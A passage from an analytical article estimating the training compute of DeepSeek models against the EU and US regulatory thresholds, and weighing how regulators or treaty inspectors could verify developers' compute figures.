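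For V4-Pro, the defensible minimum is about 9.5×10^24 FLOP, allowing for rounding and assuming that DeepSeek didn't overstate its token count. That is too low to prove that the model crossed the EU threshold. Pre-training would have needed about 340 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so an outsider can be confident that the model stayed below it, unless DeepSeek understated its token count tenfold or did an enormous amount of undisclosed post-training.

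Maximums are harder to establish because they depend on how many chips were used and for how long. Even for DeepSeek-V3, the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours could have produced 2.0×10^25 FLOP at the H800's full FP8 peak. An analyst has to assume that utilization was no higher than 50% to get a maximum just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That assumption is reasonable for a mixture-of-experts model, but the maximum still relies on DeepSeek's own figure for GPU-hours.

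A ceiling based on a company's whole stock of chips is looser still. If DeepSeek had 20,000 GPUs, as Liang reportedly told investors, and they were only as fast as H100s, they could have done 1.5×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 50% of their FP8 peak. That is above both limits, so it can't show that DeepSeek stayed under either.

### Evidence beyond the release

Erben and colleagues discuss how a regulator could verify a developer's figures. It could compare estimates based on operation counts, hardware records and energy use, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the researchers treat a discrepancy as evidence of a violation only if it exceeds a factor of ten. Even close agreement can't rule out fraud when all the inputs come from the developer. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. Cloud companies could supply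 independent records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, though a developer might split its work between several companies or own its data centres. The researchers also propose protection for whistleblowers, identity checks on large cloud customers, and a map of large computing clusters, if necessary using satellite images and energy data. Their most ambitious proposal is for chips to log their own activity for inspectors, with controls on the chip supply to ensure that every chip is monitored. In 2025, they judged that the technology for this did not yet exist.

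A treaty would be harder to verify than a domestic law, because a government might help its own developers hide a training run. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even the EU would need foreign cooperation to check cloud records. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would need guaranteed access to data centres and records in every member country, and a way to find undeclared clusters. Published weights and papers could help them decide where to look, but a state that wanted to hide a training run could choose not to release the model.
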